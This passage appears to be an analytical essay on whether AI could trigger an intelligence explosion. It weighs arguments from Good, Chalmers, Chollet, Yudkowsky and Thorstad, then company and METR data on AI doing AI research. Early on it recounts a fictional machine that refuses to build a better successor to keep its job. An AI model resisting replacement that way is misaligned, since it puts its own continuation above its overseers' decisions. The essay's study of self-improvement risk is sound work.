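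Good compared the machine with a single person, but no single person would have built it. Suppose a thousand engineers take ten years to build a machine that does the work of five engineers. It would outperform any one of them, but it would need two thousand years to repeat the team's work. Two hundred copies could do it in ten years, if the work divides well and somebody pays for the computers. The argument therefore holds only if the machine, or enough copies working together, can surpass the whole community that built it.

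Good guessed that if people could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. He also mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could keep its job and gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment.

### The proportionality premise

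Chalmers split Good's argument into three steps that people can dispute separately. The first is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person. The second is that AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person will follow soon afterwards. The third is that, soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step assumes that no war, decision to stop or other obstacle intervenes.

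Getting past human-level intelligence requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but he points out that getting better at conceiving them doesn't make them more intelligent. Simulating a brain has the same limitation, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. He expected learning programs to be extendible, and language models have been so far, since developers have repeatedly improved them with more data, larger networks and better training.

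The last step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every system can build one that is 10% more intelligent than itself, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. If the gain instead halves each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

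Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he expected a 10% gain in intelligence to bring more than a 10% gain in the next generation. His evidence was that Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than an average person, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and that it confuses intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers, and it isn't obvious that his machines could design anything. The objection seems right, and it leaves the proportionality thesis with almost no support from history.

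In another version of the argument, Chalmers replaces intelligence with any ability that increases a system's power to create systems with more of that ability. Programming is a plausible candidate. This version is easier to test, but an explosion in programming ability might not bring much progress in medicine or diplomacy. He grants that the connection between such abilities is an open question.

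Machines that design machines could also improve by getting faster. If computers double in speed for every two years that their designers work, and the designers are programs running on those computers, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The first takes two years, the next one year, then six months, then three, and the whole infinite series fits into four years. Physical limits would stop this long before the end of the series. Chalmers argues that even if each generation were only slightly more intelligent, a large increase in speed would have some of the same effects as a large increase in intelligence.

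### Chollet's case for civilisation as the designer

François Chollet argued in *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that Good and his successors have misunderstood where intelligence comes from. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned one language with a few thousand words and never have read anything. He thinks most of what people call human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and other people. A scientist's own thinking may contribute no more to a discovery than one transistor does to a chip, so improving a single brain would achieve little.

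Chollet argues from history that a single human brain "is not capable of designing a greater intelligence than itself", since billions of people have lived and none of them has done it (reprinted in Mind Matters, 2018). He thinks civilisation as a whole may eventually build superhuman AI, over a long time and with countless contributors. When he considers whether those AIs could develop AI greater than themselves, his answer, as quoted by MIRI, is "No, no more than any of us can." He expects them to join the other contributors, and civilisation to use them to build better AI at much the same pace as before.

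Chollet expects people to make something more intelligent than any person, so he is not defending the simple form of the ceiling claim. He applies the ceiling to individuals, whether human or artificial, and thinks only the whole community can exceed it.

His count of billions of trials is misleading, because hardly any of those people tried. Nobody had an electronic computer before the 1940s, so a Roman farmer's failure to build an artificial mind is no evidence that it can't be done. The phrase "on its own" also sets too strict a test. No one has built a jet engine alone, starting from ore and without anybody else's knowledge, and the same evidence would show only that difficult products need a division of labour. Crivello gives a simpler answer in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, that nothing has ever happened until it happens for the first time, but this applies equally to things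 that never will happen.

Crivello's better objection is that people can't copy a brilliant scientist but could run a million copies of a brilliant program. Chollet imagines each AI as one more contributor to a civilisation of billions. If the copies outnumber the people and do most of the research, "one contributor among many" no longer describes the AI well, even if each copy contributes very little.

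### How far Yudkowsky's reply succeeds

Chollet argued that if brains were what mattered, people with extremely high IQs would take over the world. Yudkowsky's reply, published by MIRI, is that people vary too little for this to show anything, just as the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket didn't show that no primate could reach the Moon. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster. He also couldn't have had complicated new mental machinery that others lacked, because sexual reproduction breaks up rare combinations of genes. If an adaptation needs ten parts and each is present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand gets all ten, which is too rare for selection to favour the parts strongly.

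This refutes the inference from the most intelligent people to all possible minds, but it doesn't show how much a better mind could do. The example of the Moon also supports Chollet, because nobody got there alone, and a person who grew up without language or teachers would have been no closer to it than the chimpanzee. Getting there required both better brains and cumulative culture, so neither side can explain it by citing only one.

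Yudkowsky next disputes a general rule that Chollet's argument seems to need, that no single agent can get much further on a problem than a civilisation that has worked hard on it. AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample, because in three days it surpassed what people had learned about Go over thousands of years. Deep Blue was an earlier counterexample in chess. Chollet therefore has to explain why building AI is different from winning at Go.

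There are good reasons to think AI research differs from Go. AlphaGo Zero learned from 4.9 million games, each with a definite winner. If an experiment in AI research takes a day, 4.9 million of them take more than 13,000 years. Running 10,000 at a time would reduce this to 16 months but would need 10,000 times as many computers. A researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running, and there is no rule for judging afterwards whether she chose well. And AlphaGo Zero did not work on its own in Chollet's sense, because DeepMind's staff designed its network and search and provided the chips.

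Some parts of AI research resemble Go because results can be scored quickly and reliably. A program searching for a faster way to do a calculation can time each attempt at once and try again. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its own tools by testing them this way, though it did not change its language model. Go is fair evidence about these parts of the work but weak evidence about choosing a research direction, unless somebody finds a quick and reliable way to score that too.

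Finally, Yudkowsky argues that groups of people combine their abilities badly. He cites Kasparov's chess victory over the World team, and blames the team's loss on how slowly people exchange ideas by talking and writing. Crivello adds an experiment on the website Twitch, where 1.2 million people jointly played a *Pokémon* game and took 394 hours to finish it. A child can finish it in about 25.

These cases show that adding up brains exaggerates what a civilisation can do. However, the *Pokémon* players all had to steer the same character, while researchers, like Boeing's engineers, can work on different parts at the same time. The comparison therefore applies much less well to an organised community than to a crowd. Copies of an AI would also have to coordinate. They might exchange information faster than people do, but teams of AI agents have not always done better than a single agent.

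The two men also disagree about whether recursive improvement is already happening. Chollet thinks it is, and that it has produced only linear progress. He says physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as from 1900 to 1950. Yudkowsky broadly accepts this about recent science but blames bureaucracy, and points out that the world economy has grown exponentially, which refutes Chollet's more general claim that no complex system does so in practice. He also objects that Chollet uses "self-improving" so broadly that it ignores speed, which is what matters, and compares this to calling a nuclear explosion just another feedback loop.

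Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why some people have had great influence. But he thinks scientific progress has accelerated, because people use each advance to make the next one. For example, quantum physics helped engineers build computers, which physicists now use for simulations. Barak expects this to continue through better tools and understanding, without any single mind redesigning itself.

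### Harder problems and stronger researchers

Thorstad's main objection to an intelligence explosion is about growth. He argues that research gets harder as it proceeds, like fishing in a pond that is never restocked, because the easiest problems are solved first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. He attributes this decline to the problems themselves and argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not bring back the easy ones.

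He also warns against assuming that fast growth will last. A well-known model from 1960 fitted the history of world population closely and implied that the population would become infinite in 2026.

But increasing difficulty doesn't necessarily slow progress, because the researchers may be improving too. Suppose each doubling of an AI's research ability takes one and a half times as much work as the last. After each doubling, the AI does twice as much work per year, so the next doubling takes three quarters as long. If the first takes a year, the second takes nine months, and all later doublings fit within four years of the start. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months, the third takes 27, and progress slows.

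*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same comparison as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. If it is above one, improvements build on each other from one generation of AI to the next. According to the paper, progress can be rapid even when the number is below one, and the number can pass one before anybody notices an acceleration. Fast progress in AI today therefore does not by itself show that AI is causing it, since companies have also been adding staff, money and chips.

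Thorstad could accept all this, because he doesn't claim that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He argues that its defenders need to provide strong evidence that the feedback will keep outpacing the difficulty through many doublings. Neither Good nor Chalmers provided that evidence.

Bottlenecks are a separate problem, as they were at Intel. Even an AI that did nine tenths of the work instantly would make research only ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth would take as long as before. Yudkowsky guesses that making AI researchers think a thousand times faster, without speeding up their computers, might make progress about fifty times as fast. That would require thinking to take up about 98% of research time today, unless the researchers could replace many experiments with thought. That share seems too high for a field that uses much of its computing power for experiments.

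Yet even the tenfold limit would allow ten years of progress in one. Bottlenecks are a good argument against unlimited growth, but they leave room for a change most people would consider enormous. Yudkowsky replies similarly to arguments from physical limits, remarking that a supernova isn't infinitely hot but is hot enough to kill anyone nearby.

Thorstad's claim about measured performance is less convincing. He cites research which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought at best linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding, weather prediction and the like. But chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 points means about 100 to 1, so a program whose rating rises steadily is multiplying its odds against any fixed opponent. More generally, Chalmers noticed that the argument for an explosion can succeed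 on one measure of intelligence and fail on the logarithm of that measure, so a finding of linear gains means little until someone specifies which results matter.

### What companies report about AI in their own research

In 1965 Good expected people and computers working closely together to produce the best intellectual work until somebody built an ultraintelligent machine. AI companies now work this way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that people at the company wrote the code until 2023, then began copying short pieces from chatbots, and that from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about the company's figures, Claude now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released a preview of its coding agent, and each person's output of code has risen eightfold.

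Writing code is only part of research, so eight times as much code doesn't make research eight times as fast. Some of the extra code may also be code nobody would have bothered to write before.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026) work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, they compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but takes only the low-hanging ones. Suppose a tree has 80 low apples, which take a person a minute each, and 20 high ones, which take 16 minutes each. A robot that picks all the low apples has picked 80% of the fruit but saved only 20% of the time. Claude's 80% of the code could likewise account for a much smaller share of the time saved, but we can't tell from the percentage alone.

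Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from an OpenAI report on how much the company's researchers spend on coding agents. The median researcher's spending rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August, with most of the increase coming after late July. Willison's best guess is that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. At $150 an hour, $600 pays for four hours of a person's work, so the agents have become a substantial part of the cost of research. The chart doesn't measure what OpenAI got for this spending.

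Neither company's figures show one system designing its successor. Anthropic counts code per person and OpenAI counts dollars per researcher, so both measure research that people do with the help of AI. The figures describe institutions that include AI systems, as Chollet's account would predict. Vinding similarly says of technology in general that human ingenuity is one component of a large system of tools that designs the next tools. But a component whose share of any part of the work rises from 5% to 80% is changing the system quickly, and Chollet expected AI to make no such difference to the pace.

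The companies also collected these figures themselves and choose which measures to publish, and they have an interest in impressing investors and customers. The figures may well be accurate, but outsiders can't check the code or the accounts.

### Tests from outside the companies

METR has run a test that outsiders can follow, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times faster, an average gain of about 4.4% each. As in the MATLAB contests, the large overall gain came from many small changes.

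METR asked two of the most active contributors how long their improvements had taken, and had an AI model estimate the effort. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% increase in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. If the same rate applied throughout, the 33-fold gain would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of one person's full-time work. METR says its estimate is very uncertain.

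METR then gave six AI models the record from March 2026 and a budget of up to $10,000 to improve it, enough to pay people for a gain of about 4%. So far, the agents have made only small contributions. The test is demanding because people had already found most of the easy improvements. It comes closer than the company figures to showing a system that works on its own to improve how people build AI, but people still set the goal, chose the score and wrote the program that the agents started from.

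### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure the whole loop. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any technology that contributes to its own improvement, and others only for AI that improves itself without people. They ask instead whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

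In their basic model, researchers improve the algorithms used to train AI, better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI helps to improve the algorithms again. They measure the quality of algorithms by how little computation is needed to reach a given level of ability. By one simple version of this measure, algorithms became 700 times more efficient between 2019 and 2026. The strength of the loop depends on three numbers:

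- *a* is the percentage by which 1% better algorithms directly speed up further improvement. It is low if the remaining ideas are harder to find.
- *b* is the percentage by which 1% better algorithms make AI more capable.
- *c* is the percentage by which 1% more capable AI speeds up the improvement of algorithms.

The speed here is the absolute amount of improvement per year, so it has to grow in step with the algorithms just to keep their percentage growth constant. The acceleration sustains itself if

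*a* + *bc* > 1.

With invented values of *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.8, the total is 0.9, and growth gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and *c* rises to 1.2, the total is 1.1, and growth speeds up. The formula covers Thorstad's two main objections, because harder problems lower *a* and bottlenecks lower *c*. For instance, a more capable AI will help researchers less if they run short of computers for experiments.

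The formula also shows a gap in Good's argument. Even if AI can do everything that human researchers do, at the same cost, the total is still below one if *a* and *b* are low enough, and no explosion follows. The total can also exceed one while people still do part of the research, so a self-sustaining acceleration would not by itself show that one system was designing its successor.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the loop's strength using an index of AI capabilities from Epoch AI. By their calculation, acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that since the launch of coding agents, each point has added about 9%. Over ten points, this would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about four times at the threshold. The loop therefore seems too weak to sustain an acceleration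 at present. But the return per point has been rising, and they don't rule out that it could soon pass the threshold.

The 9% figure is a rough calculation from reports of how much AI helps engineers, so any errors in those reports affect it too. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They also don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. With an estimate this uncertain, the gap between 9% and 15% is too small to treat as a safety margin.

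The companies have better data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide their research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI has produced. That share would be a much better measure of who is designing the next system than the share of code AI writes. Someone would still have to decide whether to credit the AI with an advance when a person chose the problem, an agent found the solution and a colleague noticed that it mattered.
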